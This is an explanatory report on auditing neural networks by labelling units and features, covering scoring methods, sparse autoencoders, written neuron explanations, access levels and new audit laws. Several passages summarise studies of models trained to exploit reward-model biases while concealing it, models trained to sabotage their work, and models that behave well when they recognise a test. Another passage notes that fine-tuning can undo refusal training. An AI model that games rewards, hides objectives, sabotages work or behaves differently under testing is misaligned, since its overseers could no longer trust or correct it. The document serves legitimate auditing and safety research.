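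Neither the chest X-ray study nor the skin-lesion study reports that a regulator or independent auditor has accepted its evidence. In the skin-lesion study, the same researchers trained the classifier, wrote the lists of concepts, audited the network and corrected it. Fraunhofer HHI (2025), the institute that developed SemanticLens, announced the method's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and listed audits among the method's uses, but named no outside body that had used it for an audit.

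## Language models and annotated text

A unit in a language model produces one activation for each token of a text, much as a convolutional unit produces one for each location in an image. Annotators mark words or passages instead of image regions, and an auditor can calculate precision, recall and IoU as before. The auditor must also decide what to count, because tokens, words and concepts rarely have the same boundaries.

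Suppose an auditor is examining a model that ranks job applications and wants to know whether one unit detects people's names. The applications contain 100 names, and the model splits each into three tokens. The unit fires on the last token of every name and nowhere else. If she scores each token separately, the unit's recall is 33% and its IoU is 0.33. If she counts a name as found when the unit fires anywhere in it, both scores are perfect. Counting whole names seems fairer, since a model can often recognise a name only after reading all of it.

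Most large language models process text from left to right, so a unit's activation cannot depend on later words. An annotator who reads "Jordan and her team" marks "Jordan" as a person. At that token, nothing the model has processed rules out the country, so a unit that accurately detects people might fire only at "her". Scoring token by token would count this as one miss and one false firing.

For a property of a whole passage, such as its language, researchers can average a unit's activations over the passage. The average hides which words the unit responds to, so a unit that fires only on French nouns can look like a unit for French. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) therefore used averages to find candidate units and then checked their activations on individual tokens.

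### Neurons and learned features

Single neurons in language models are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept.

A layer with four neurons can represent six phrases, only one of which can occur at a time, by using a different pair of neurons for each phrase. Suppose each phrase activates both of its neurons at a level of 1, and "social security" uses neurons 1 and 2. The sum of those two activations is then 2 for "social security" and at most 1 for any other phrase. But neuron 1 belongs to three pairs, so if the phrases are equally common, the label "social security" has a precision of only 33% on neuron 1, even though the layer represents the phrase perfectly.

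The scheme fails when phrases can occur together. One phrase on neurons 1 and 3 and another on neurons 2 and 4 would activate all four, including the neurons that encode "social security", even if that phrase were absent. Superposition therefore suits concepts that exclude each other, such as different phrases ending at the same token. Gurnee and colleagues found a real case in which three neurons in one layer each fired for "social security" and for many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they tested.

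Researchers train sparse autoencoders to undo this mixing. Let $h$ be the list of activations that a layer produces at one token. In a common design, the autoencoder turns $h$ into a much longer list $f$ and then rebuilds an approximation of $h$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

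The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the sum, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps most entries of $f$ at zero. The columns of $W_d$ have a fixed length, since otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the sum by shrinking $f$ and lengthening the columns, without changing the reconstruction. Each entry of $f$ is a feature with one activation per token, so an auditor can score it against annotations like any other unit. In the example with four neurons, a successful autoencoder would have six features, one for each phrase.

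Autoencoders learn without annotations, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to. An auditor who already has annotations for a concept can instead train a linear probe, a weighted combination of activations fitted to detect it. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* cites 2025 results in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes. Autoencoders are more useful to an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for.

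### Searching for neurons with annotated text

Gurnee and colleagues used probes to search the seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters for single neurons that match any of over 100 concepts, including parts of speech, programming languages and people's occupations. Their method, sparse probing, limits a probe to at most $k$ neurons. When $k$ is 1, the search resembles the 2017 procedure for images, except that it fits a separate firing threshold for each neuron-concept pair.

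The simplest version ranks neurons by their average activation on examples of the concept minus their average activation on other examples. For instance, a neuron that averages 2.5 on French passages and 0.5 on the rest would score 2 for French.

The researchers then trained a classifier on the top $k$ neurons and measured its F1 on held-out text. At the best layer for each concept, F1 averaged 0.83 with one neuron and 0.89 with eight. Classifiers trained on randomly chosen neurons scored 0.57 and 0.76.

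An F1 of 0.83 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.71, far above the scores in the image studies. Much of the difference comes from the test data, in which 11% to 50% of examples showed the concept. Labeling every example as positive gives an F1 of 0.33 when the concept appears in 20% of examples, and 0.67 when it appears in half.

Precision would be much lower where the concept is rare. A neuron that fires on 90% of a concept's examples and 5% of others has a precision of about 82% and an F1 of 0.86 if 20% of examples show the concept. Its precision drops to about 0.2% if only one token in 10,000 does.

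The choice of examples without the concept matters just as much. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but in the raw counts less than half of its firings were on titles and the rest were on section headings. A random sample of other tokens contains very few headings, so the test barely penalised the neuron for firing on them.

For phrases such as "prime factors", the researchers compared each phrase with others that shared one of its words. Many neurons passed this test almost perfectly but also fired on a huge variety of other phrases in a wider body of text. Looking at the strongest activations would not have exposed this. For one of these neurons, 16 of the 20 strongest examples in 10 billion tokens were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

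Annotating a narrow set of examples can also hide a neuron's link to a sensitive trait. The researchers used athletes' names to find neurons for several kinds of athlete. On wider text, most of these neurons responded to the sport in general, but the "ice hockey player" neuron seemed to respond to Canada. An auditor who tested only athletes' names could mistake a nationality neuron for a profession neuron.

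The evidence that models use these neurons is mixed. Setting a French neuron in the smallest model to zero increased the model's prediction error on French text by 8% on average, with little effect on other languages. In the largest model, removing one such neuron increased the error by only 0.2%. Removing neurons that matched people's sex or occupation had very little effect on the model's answers about those facts. The researchers suggest that the model had computed the facts earlier, or that other neurons carry the same information.

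### Testing written explanations

Many labels for neurons in language models are sentences written by another model. In a 2023 project led by Steven Bills, GPT-4 read texts on which a neuron fired and wrote an explanation, such as "color-related words". It did this for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. To score an explanation, GPT-4 used it to predict the neuron's activations on ten text samples, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

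Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put them in sentences, to test whether the neuron fired when it should. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fitted the explanation. They checked the results by hand, found over 95% of the sentences valid, and removed the invalid and ambiguous ones.

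The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. If we treat the neuron as the detector, recall was 64% and precision was 50% (the paper uses these two terms the other way around). So the explanations are informative, but they are wrong too often for an auditor to rely on one without testing it.

The firing threshold may explain part of the low precision. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, although the explanations were meant to describe a neuron's strongest activations. The precision also depends on how many sentences of each kind the test contained, so it could be quite different in ordinary text.

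GPT-4's scores could miss these errors because they were based on only five strongly activating samples and five random ones, which would rarely include text that fits the explanation but doesn't activate the neuron. Across the 300 explanations, the correlation between GPT-4's score and F1 was −0.1. This is only weak evidence against the scores, because all 300 explanations had scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to hide any relationship.

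Combining neurons raised F1, but it raised the random baseline faster. A trained probe on 16 neurons with similar explanations reached 0.73, while one on 16 random neurons reached 0.69. An auditor who reports a score for a group of units therefore also needs to report the score for a random group of the same size.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses the neurons. For example, given "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. They replaced a neuron's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is" and checked whether the answer changed to 2001. Across several tasks, they compared three ways of choosing which neurons to replace. Neurons chosen by GPT-4's explanations usually did no better than random ones. The main exception was neurons for numbers. Neurons that fired on the relevant words and not on others did much better. In the first layer, the 20%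 of neurons that best matched the relevant words accounted for 80% of the effect.

This result favours matching neurons to marked words over trusting a written description. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers used the test inputs to choose the matching neurons. The successful groups also contained hundreds of neurons, and no single neuron changed the model's behaviour in any of the tasks.

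Written explanations can be too vague to test. One describes sentence-ending punctuation, "specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on question marks. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to". An auditor has to turn such a phrase into a rule for marking text before calculating a score, and another auditor may choose a different rule.

Researchers have since written explanations for neurons and autoencoder features in newer models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Scoring by prediction is still common. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* lists eleven studies that use it and warns that a high score may reflect the skill of the predicting model instead of the quality of the description. It also notes that changing the prompt or the model that writes the description can change the description.

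### Concepts without agreed annotations

Grammar, languages and named entities (people, places and organisations) have large labelled corpora, but people did not make all of these labels by hand. Gurnee and colleagues used several sources:

| Concept | Source of the labels |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech, verb tense | A corpus with grammatical annotations |
| Language of a passage | Labels in European Parliament records |
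| Programming language | Software, for files it classified with over 90% confidence |
| Sex, occupation | Wikidata, matched by name |
| Capital letters, mathematical notation | Simple rules applied to the text |

Each source has its own kind of error. For instance, when several people in Wikidata shared a name, the researchers chose the one with the most complete entry, so a text about an obscure person would be labeled with a famous namesake's occupation.

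An auditor may care more about deception, but no such corpus is an obvious choice for studying it. Annotators can mark false statements, but some of these may be honest mistakes. To mark deception in a model's own answers, annotators would have to know what the model represents as true, which the auditor is trying to find out. They could more easily mark stories in which a character lies, but a unit that fires on those stories might not fire when the model misleads a user.

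Even labels for falsehood can mislead. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a "falsehood" neuron using a dataset of true and false statements, and small groups of neurons distinguished the two poorly. A probe on about 1,024 neurons reached 90% accuracy in the best layer, but the researchers suspect that it detected surprising sentence endings rather than falsehood.

Awareness of being tested is similarly hard to annotate. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript in which a model reasons in writing about whether a request is real or a test. Annotators could mark that passage, but they would have no reason to mark an answer if the same suspicion influenced it without appearing in the text. If a unit fired on both, the unmarked answer would count as an error.

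Annotators may also disagree. Suppose two people each mark 50 of 1,000 passages as deceptive, and 20 of those passages are the same. They give the same answer for 94% of the passages, but the IoU between their marks is only 20/80, or 0.25. A unit that exactly copied one person would score 0.25 against the other. An auditor should report the IoU between annotators alongside the unit's score, because a low score might reflect an unclear concept rather than a bad unit.

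Language models can annotate far more text than people can. Oikarinen and colleagues compare methods from six studies of language-model units, and only the sparse-probing study used an existing labelled dataset. The others relied on a model to judge text, predict activations or write test examples. A model's labels are not human annotations, even if the format is the same, and their accuracy can vary by concept. Most of the mistakes Huang and colleagues found in GPT-3.5's sentences involved spelling, because the model does not have direct access to the letters in a token.

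A small error rate can also make most of the marks for a rare concept wrong. If 100 of 100,000 passages are deceptive, and a model marks 90 of them along with 1% of the rest, it produces 90 correct marks and 999 wrong ones. A unit that detected deception perfectly would have an IoU of only 90/1,099, or 0.08, against these marks. People could remove the wrong marks by reviewing the 1,089 marked passages, which is a manageable amount of work. They would also need to read a sample of the unmarked passages to estimate how many deceptive ones the model had missed.

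### The 2025 auditing exercise

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover an objective that a model had been trained to hide. They trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about reward models, which score answers during training. The documents described 52 fictional biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of these biases and for concealing that it did so. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models supposedly prefer.

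Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this:

| Team | Access | What led to the objective | Total researcher hours |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | Weights, training data, autoencoders | A feature for reward-model biases | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, autoencoders | Odd behaviour, then a feature for reward-model biases | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no autoencoders | Suspicious outputs, then searches of the training data | 10 |
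| 4 | Inputs and outputs only | Did not find it | Over 70 |

Team 1's researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the features that were active on the full stop. The researcher went through almost 200 features before finding one that led to the invented documents. Inspecting the word "behaviors" instead would have led there much sooner, so the length of such a search can depend heavily on the choice of token.

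Nobody scored the features against independent human annotations. The teams interpreted a feature by reading the training texts on which it was most active, which is closer to checking precision at a high threshold than to measuring recall. This was enough for their purpose because they used features only to find documents, which they could then read for themselves. A misleading feature would have wasted their time without making the final report wrong.

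Marks and colleagues later found that the features may not have been necessary. They gave Team 1's sentence to a small search model that had no access to the audited model, and it ranked one of the invented documents 20th out of 4.5 million text sequences. Features helped where this kind of search usually failed, such as when the starting point was a chocolate recipe with no mention of AI. In another test, 83 of a million features were active on more than 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn, and two of those 83 concerned reward-model biases. However, the researchers had noticed one of these two features before they thought of the test, so the result is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

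The exercise is even weaker evidence about the value of access to a model's weights. Team 3 could have used the weights but relied on outputs and training data, so Team 4 may have failed mainly because it had no training data. The exercise had only four teams, which differed in size and background. The task was also unusually easy in one respect, because the training data contained explicit statements of the hidden information.

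However, the invented documents would make a good test of feature labels, because the researchers know exactly which texts they added. About 450 of the 4.5 million sequences (0.01%) came from these documents. A feature that fired on 360 of those 450 sequences and on one in 10,000 of the others would have 80% recall but 44% precision, because it would also fire on about 450 ordinary sequences. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar model and its datasets in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so outside researchers can try such tests.

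### Feature labels in developers' reports

A developer can also run a successful audit without feature labels. In the 2026 exercise by Treutlein and colleagues, an Anthropic researcher examined five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which the company had trained to sabotage its work. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for him to review, and he identified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three models trained to sabotage. He identified the other two by reading the most suspicious conversations.

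This audit relied on behaviour, so its success is not evidence that feature labels work. It also used models that had not learned to hide their sabotage. Labels would be most valuable for models that do hide it, or that behave well because they recognise a test, but these models also have the fewest reliable annotations.

If a developer reports a feature label, outsiders need its error rates to interpret it. Suppose the developer reports that a "deception" feature fired in only 4 of 2,000 conversations. If the feature detects 20% of deceptive conversations and never fires on honest ones, about 20 of the 2,000 were deceptive. If it fires on 0.2% of honest conversations, all four firings could be false alarms. To tell these cases apart, a reader would need to know the feature's precision and recall on similar conversations, the threshold that counted as firing, and whether people or another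 model decided which conversations were deceptive.

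## What access and audit rules allow

A developer can measure the error rates of its own feature labels, but an outside auditor can check those figures only with the developer's cooperation. The auditor needs activations from the model that customers use, on inputs that the developer didn't choose. The main new audit laws don't clearly give auditors a right to either.

### What an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access between black-box and white-box. With grey-box access, an auditor sees some internal information, such as activations. With de facto white-box access, she can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as its training data, code and internal test results. For the doorbell camera, the four claims would need roughly this much:

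| Claim | What the auditor needs | Level of access |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Activations on her annotated pictures | Grey-box |
| Deployment | Activations on real doorstep pictures, and proof that customers get this model | Grey-box and outside-the-box |
| Use | The ability to switch units off and rerun the model | De facto white-box |
| Absence | Activations from every layer she searches, for single units and combinations | Grey-box, if it covers the whole network |

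None of the claims requires a copy of the weights, which is what developers most fear losing.

To prove that she examined the right model, the auditor can compute a digital fingerprint of its weights and compare it with the fingerprint of the weights on the company's servers. If even one weight differs, the fingerprints will almost certainly differ. But she has to trust that the company showed her the right servers, so she should also buy ordinary cameras and compare their results with the audited model's on the same pictures. If the two models disagreed on 1% of pictures, the chance of seeing no disagreement in 300 random pictures would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%.

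Two networks can give identical results and still have different units, as with the rotated network from 2017, so matching results don't establish that a correct label for unit 16 in one is also correct for unit 16 in the other. Companies often deploy a compressed version of a network, with weights stored less precisely, to save computing costs. Compression changes the fingerprint and can push activations across the firing threshold, so the auditor should label the units of the compressed version.

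Control of the probe dataset matters as much as access to the model. Changing the dataset gave about half the units in one scene classifier very different labels, and a developer who supplies the pictures can alter labels on purpose. Only the developer has a large collection of real doorstep pictures, but the auditor can ask for a numbered list of every visit in a given month and pick 10,000 at random herself. To check that the list is complete, she can send 50 people with their hoods up to houses with cameras, then look for their visits in the list. If the developer had left out a random 10% of hooded visits, the chance that all 50 would still appear would be $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

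When an auditor runs her pictures on the developer's machines, the developer can see them and could train the next model on them, so she needs new pictures for each audit.

### The case for white-box access

Much of Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access is unrelated to neuron labels and rests on the argument that such access lets auditors find failures more efficiently. With the weights, an auditor can calculate in one pass how a small change to each pixel would affect the result, and use this to build a picture that makes the model fail. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so estimating these effects from outputs, by changing one number at a time, would take about 150,000 queries. Casper and colleagues also note that some of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from white-box attacks that researchers had developed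 on open models.

White-box access also allows fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of new examples can undo most of this training. An auditor who fine-tunes the model this way learns what it could do if someone stole or modified it.

The argument for white-box access is weaker for interpretability, where Casper and colleagues mostly describe what the tools might offer. An auditor could accept the whole argument without ever labeling a neuron.

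Companies have argued for less access. While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google claimed that input/output testing will always be a better way to verify a system's performance than "direct access to source code". Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. Even if Google were right about source code, auditors might still need activations, because the code that trains a network contains almost no information about which concepts its units will detect.

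### Security and trade secrets

The more serious objection is that an audit could leak the model. A competitor could then copy years of work, and criminals could remove the safeguards. Withholding the weights doesn't fully remove this risk, because an auditor can sometimes work them out. For example, if a unit multiplies each of 512 inputs by a weight and adds the results to a constant, an auditor who records the inputs and the total for 513 suitable pictures can solve 513 equations for the 512 weights and the constant. Casper and colleagues warn of such reconstruction and suggest that developers should be able to object to particular requests and have someone else decide.

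Checking the match claim for one hood unit is much less risky, since it takes only one number per picture. An auditor could learn very little about the rest of the network from ten thousand of these numbers.

Casper and colleagues describe safeguards for audits that need more access. Auditors could work through an application programming interface (API), which would accept their instructions and return results while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In one version, auditors get full access to a mock model and mock data, use them to write tests, and then submit the tests to run on the real model. This would suit neuron labels because the auditor would have to fix her threshold and pass mark before seeing any results from the real model. However, designing an API that is secure and still flexible enough for a thorough audit remains an open research problem.

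Auditors who need unrestricted access could instead work in a secure room on the developer's premises. This is expensive, but the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites in person. Financial auditing has legal safeguards that AI audits could copy, including confidentiality clauses, agreed terms for each audit and laws against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on secrets, since AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers.

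These safeguards seem adequate for labelling units, but they don't address the developer's other reason for refusing access: the auditor might find something embarrassing. Casper and colleagues expect developers to keep limiting access unless the law requires more.

### What the laws require

In 2026, two American states passed laws on AI audits, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. None of the provisions on audits and evaluations mentions evidence about internal representations:

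| Law | Who has duties | Access | Evidence about internal representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Providers of general-purpose models | The Commission can request access to the model | Permitted |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | Auditors get all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Permitted, and necessary in some cases |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | No right of access | Permitted if the auditor can get it |

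Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if the information it has requested from the provider is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts for this, and it can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. This wording seems broad enough to cover activations and ablation. But the right belongs to the Commission, so auditors it hasn't appointed can't use it.

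The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and healthcare. Once these rules apply, notified bodies will assess some systems by checking documents and running tests. Verma and colleagues note that explainability is a central principle of the Act, but that the Act specifies no techniques for achieving it in an audit. They think this leaves room to develop and validate methods. A company and its auditor could also disagree about whether a neuron label counts as an explanation, and the Act would not settle the question.

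According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require independent annual audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that makes doorbell cameras is unlikely to qualify. The Act also addresses catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so discrimination against people in hoods would fall outside it.

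The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which includes following its own published safety framework and not making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Neuron labels could be relevant to both. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to delay any model whose "deception" feature fires in more than 0.1% of test conversations. The auditor would have to check whether the developer kept this promise, so she would have a good argument that the activations are "reasonably necessary". But if the feature detects only 20% of deceptive conversations, the developer could keep the promise and still release a model that often deceives. The auditor's report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, which may be the best place to criticise such a test.

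It is less clear whether "materials" covers the auditor running her own probe dataset through the model. The developer may also restrict note-taking and copying, or require her to work on its premises. Strict limits could prevent her from keeping the activations and annotations that another auditor would need to check her scores.

The public may see even less. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days but can redact it to protect trade secrets or security. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. If a company redacted its firing threshold and concept list as trade secrets, readers might learn that a unit passed a test but not what the test measured or what counted as passing.

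California's AB 1405 regulates auditors instead of developers. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors will be allowed to conduct a "covered AI audit" from 2029. Such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An audit of a doorbell camera could be covered if another state law required such controls. Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and must explain the basis for any claim that their own methods are accurate or valid. An auditor who sold neuron labelling as a reliable method would therefore have to give her reasons in a public registry, although she could redact trade secrets.

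Auditors in California must also report any material gaps in the evidence or access available to them. If a company refused to provide activations that the auditor needed, she would have to disclose this. They can't audit systems that they designed or developed for the client, which would rule out an arrangement like the one in the skin-lesion study. (Licensed accountants can meet these requirements by following their own professional standards.)

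Auditors must keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years. This could be difficult for someone who audits one company under both states' laws, since the company could use its rights in Illinois to stop her from keeping materials. It would help her to agree beforehand on who will store the activation records and how she can get them back.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 together with SB 813, which sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, according to CIO Dive. A federal law may follow. DLA Piper mentions a bipartisan discussion draft called the "Great American AI Act", and the Illinois law would let developers comply through designated federal rules if those require equivalent audits.

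### Proposed standards for interpretability

Laws that require auditors to follow recognised standards have little effect where no such standards exist. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to develop them for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour.

Their main example concerns small networks that had learned group operations, such as combining two reshufflings of the same objects into one. Two peer-reviewed papers, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), reached contradictory conclusions about how the networks did this. A later paper, *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2025), found that each was partly right, but that their results couldn't be compared directly because their methods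 differed.

The disagreement between the papers is worrying for auditors because the networks were tiny and the task was pure mathematics, so bad annotations can't explain it. But it concerned an entire mechanism, and checking whether one unit fires on marked hoods is much simpler. Two auditors with the same activations, annotations and threshold should get the same score.

Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that don't fit in a paper. The community would gradually turn the lessons into guidelines. Software would also record which evidence each claim depends on. If someone discovered that annotators had missed most of the hoods at night, for example, the software would warn everyone relying on a label based on those annotations.

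They give some early examples of guidelines:

| Risk | What the auditor should check |
|---|---|
| An explanation holds only for the original data | Test it on held-out and altered inputs |
| Researchers show only their best examples | Use random or complete data and report failures |
| The method finds patterns in anything | Run it on random models or scrambled labels |
| The evidence is only a correlation | Use ablation or another intervention |
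| A learned feature misses some cases of its concept | Measure recall |

The last risk can arise through absorption, in which a more specific feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs. A "person's name" feature might not fire on "Einstein" because the autoencoder has a separate Einstein feature. The general feature would then have low recall even though the model recognises the name.

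These guidelines are sensible but too general to settle a dispute. Two auditors could run the search on scrambled labels, one with 10 repetitions and the other with 1,000, and set very different pass marks. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are high-level and say that nobody should rely on an auditing system until people have tested it in practice. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. The platform doesn't yet have active users, so auditors have to write their own detailed rules for now.

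### Cheaper ways to answer the question

A critic could reply that auditors rarely need to examine neurons. An auditor could test whether the doorbell software reacts to hoods by photographing 200 people with their hoods up and again with their hoods down, keeping everything else the same. Suppose 80 people trigger an alert with their hoods up and 20 do with their hoods down, with 16 people counted in both groups. Raising the hood then increases the alert rate by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23 to 37. The test requires no access to the network, and it covers the whole product, including any filters that operate after the network.

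Labelling units takes much more time. If two people each spend one minute marking each of 20,000 pictures, the annotation alone takes about 667 hours. An auditor can reuse those marks for every unit in the network, but she still needs the paired photographs to learn whether the units affect alerts.

Many other audit questions are about outputs or procedures. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and an auditor can compare how often a tool selects different groups without seeing the model's activations. An Illinois auditor can find most of what they must check in documents, such as whether the company reviewed its safety framework on time. The researcher who identified Anthropic's three sabotaging models in 2026 did so by reading conversations.

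The critic is right about most of these cases, but tests that take little effort have limits. If a model misbehaves on one input in 100,000, an auditor who tries 10,000 random inputs has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. A model that recognises tests might behave well in all of them. Process checks can confirm that a company ran a test, but not whether the test was any good. Casper and colleagues worry that such weak audits can do harm by making people trust a system that deserves more scrutiny.

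Neuron labels help with rare failures only if someone has annotated the right concept, and an auditor who could annotate it could often test for the failure directly. Labels are more promising for discovery. If an auditor found that an unexpected unit strongly affects alerts, a label might help her decide what to photograph next, and she would then have a reason to pay for the annotations.

### A specimen finding

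A finding about one unit should contain enough detail for another auditor to repeat the work. This invented example uses the counts from the original doorbell table as the results of a held-out test. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | Unit 212 fires on doorstep pictures that show a raised hood |
| Model | Visitor classifier, version 4.2, in the compressed form used in service |
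| Identity check | Weights match the fingerprint from the company's servers; results match for 300 of 300 pictures from shop-bought cameras |
| Layer | Last convolutional layer, 512 units; each unit's activation is its highest value anywhere in the picture |
| Probe dataset | 20,000 pictures that the auditor drew at random from one month of visits; half for choosing labels, half for testing them |
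| Concept list | 40 concepts, fixed before the search; two people marked every picture, and the IoU between their hood marks is 0.90 |
| Sample counts in the test half | 500 raised hoods, 260 umbrellas, 640 shadowed faces; six concepts have fewer than 50 examples |
| Firing threshold | 3.1, the level that 4% of pictures in the first half exceeded |
| Pass mark | IoU of 0.30, fixed before the test |
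| Precision | 300 of 400 firings, or 75% (71% to 79%) |
| Recall | 300 of 500 hoods, or 60% (56% to 64%) |
| IoU | 0.50 (0.46 to 0.54) |
| Shuffled annotations | The best score in the layer reached 0.06 in only 50 of 1,000 searches |
| Shadow control | Fires on 12 of 200 bareheaded visitors with shadowed faces, and on 116 of 200 hooded visitors in bright light |
| Ablation | Over 200 pairs of pictures, hoods raised the alert rate by 30 points with the unit and 27 without it, a reduction of 3 points (−1 to 7) |
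| Gaps | No access to training data; no pictures from other months |

The auditor's conclusion might be:

> During the month sampled, unit 212 fired on most visitors with raised hoods. About a quarter of its firings were on visitors without them. Hoods make alerts more likely, but the auditor did not establish that this effect depends on unit 212. These results apply only to version 4.2.

The shadow control is the main reason to prefer the label "hood" to "shadowed face". The unit fired on 58% of hooded visitors in bright light but only 6% of bareheaded visitors in shadow. The ablation result is inconclusive because its interval includes zero. Other units may also detect hoods, so the auditor should next remove all the units labelled "hood" together.

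The intervals for precision, recall and IoU assume that the pictures are independent, so they are too narrow if the same people visit the same houses repeatedly. If the 500 hooded pictures showed only 100 people, five times each, and the unit always responded to a given person in the same way, the interval for recall would widen to about 50% to 69%. The auditor could avoid this by including only one picture of each person, or by resampling people instead of pictures when calculating the intervals.
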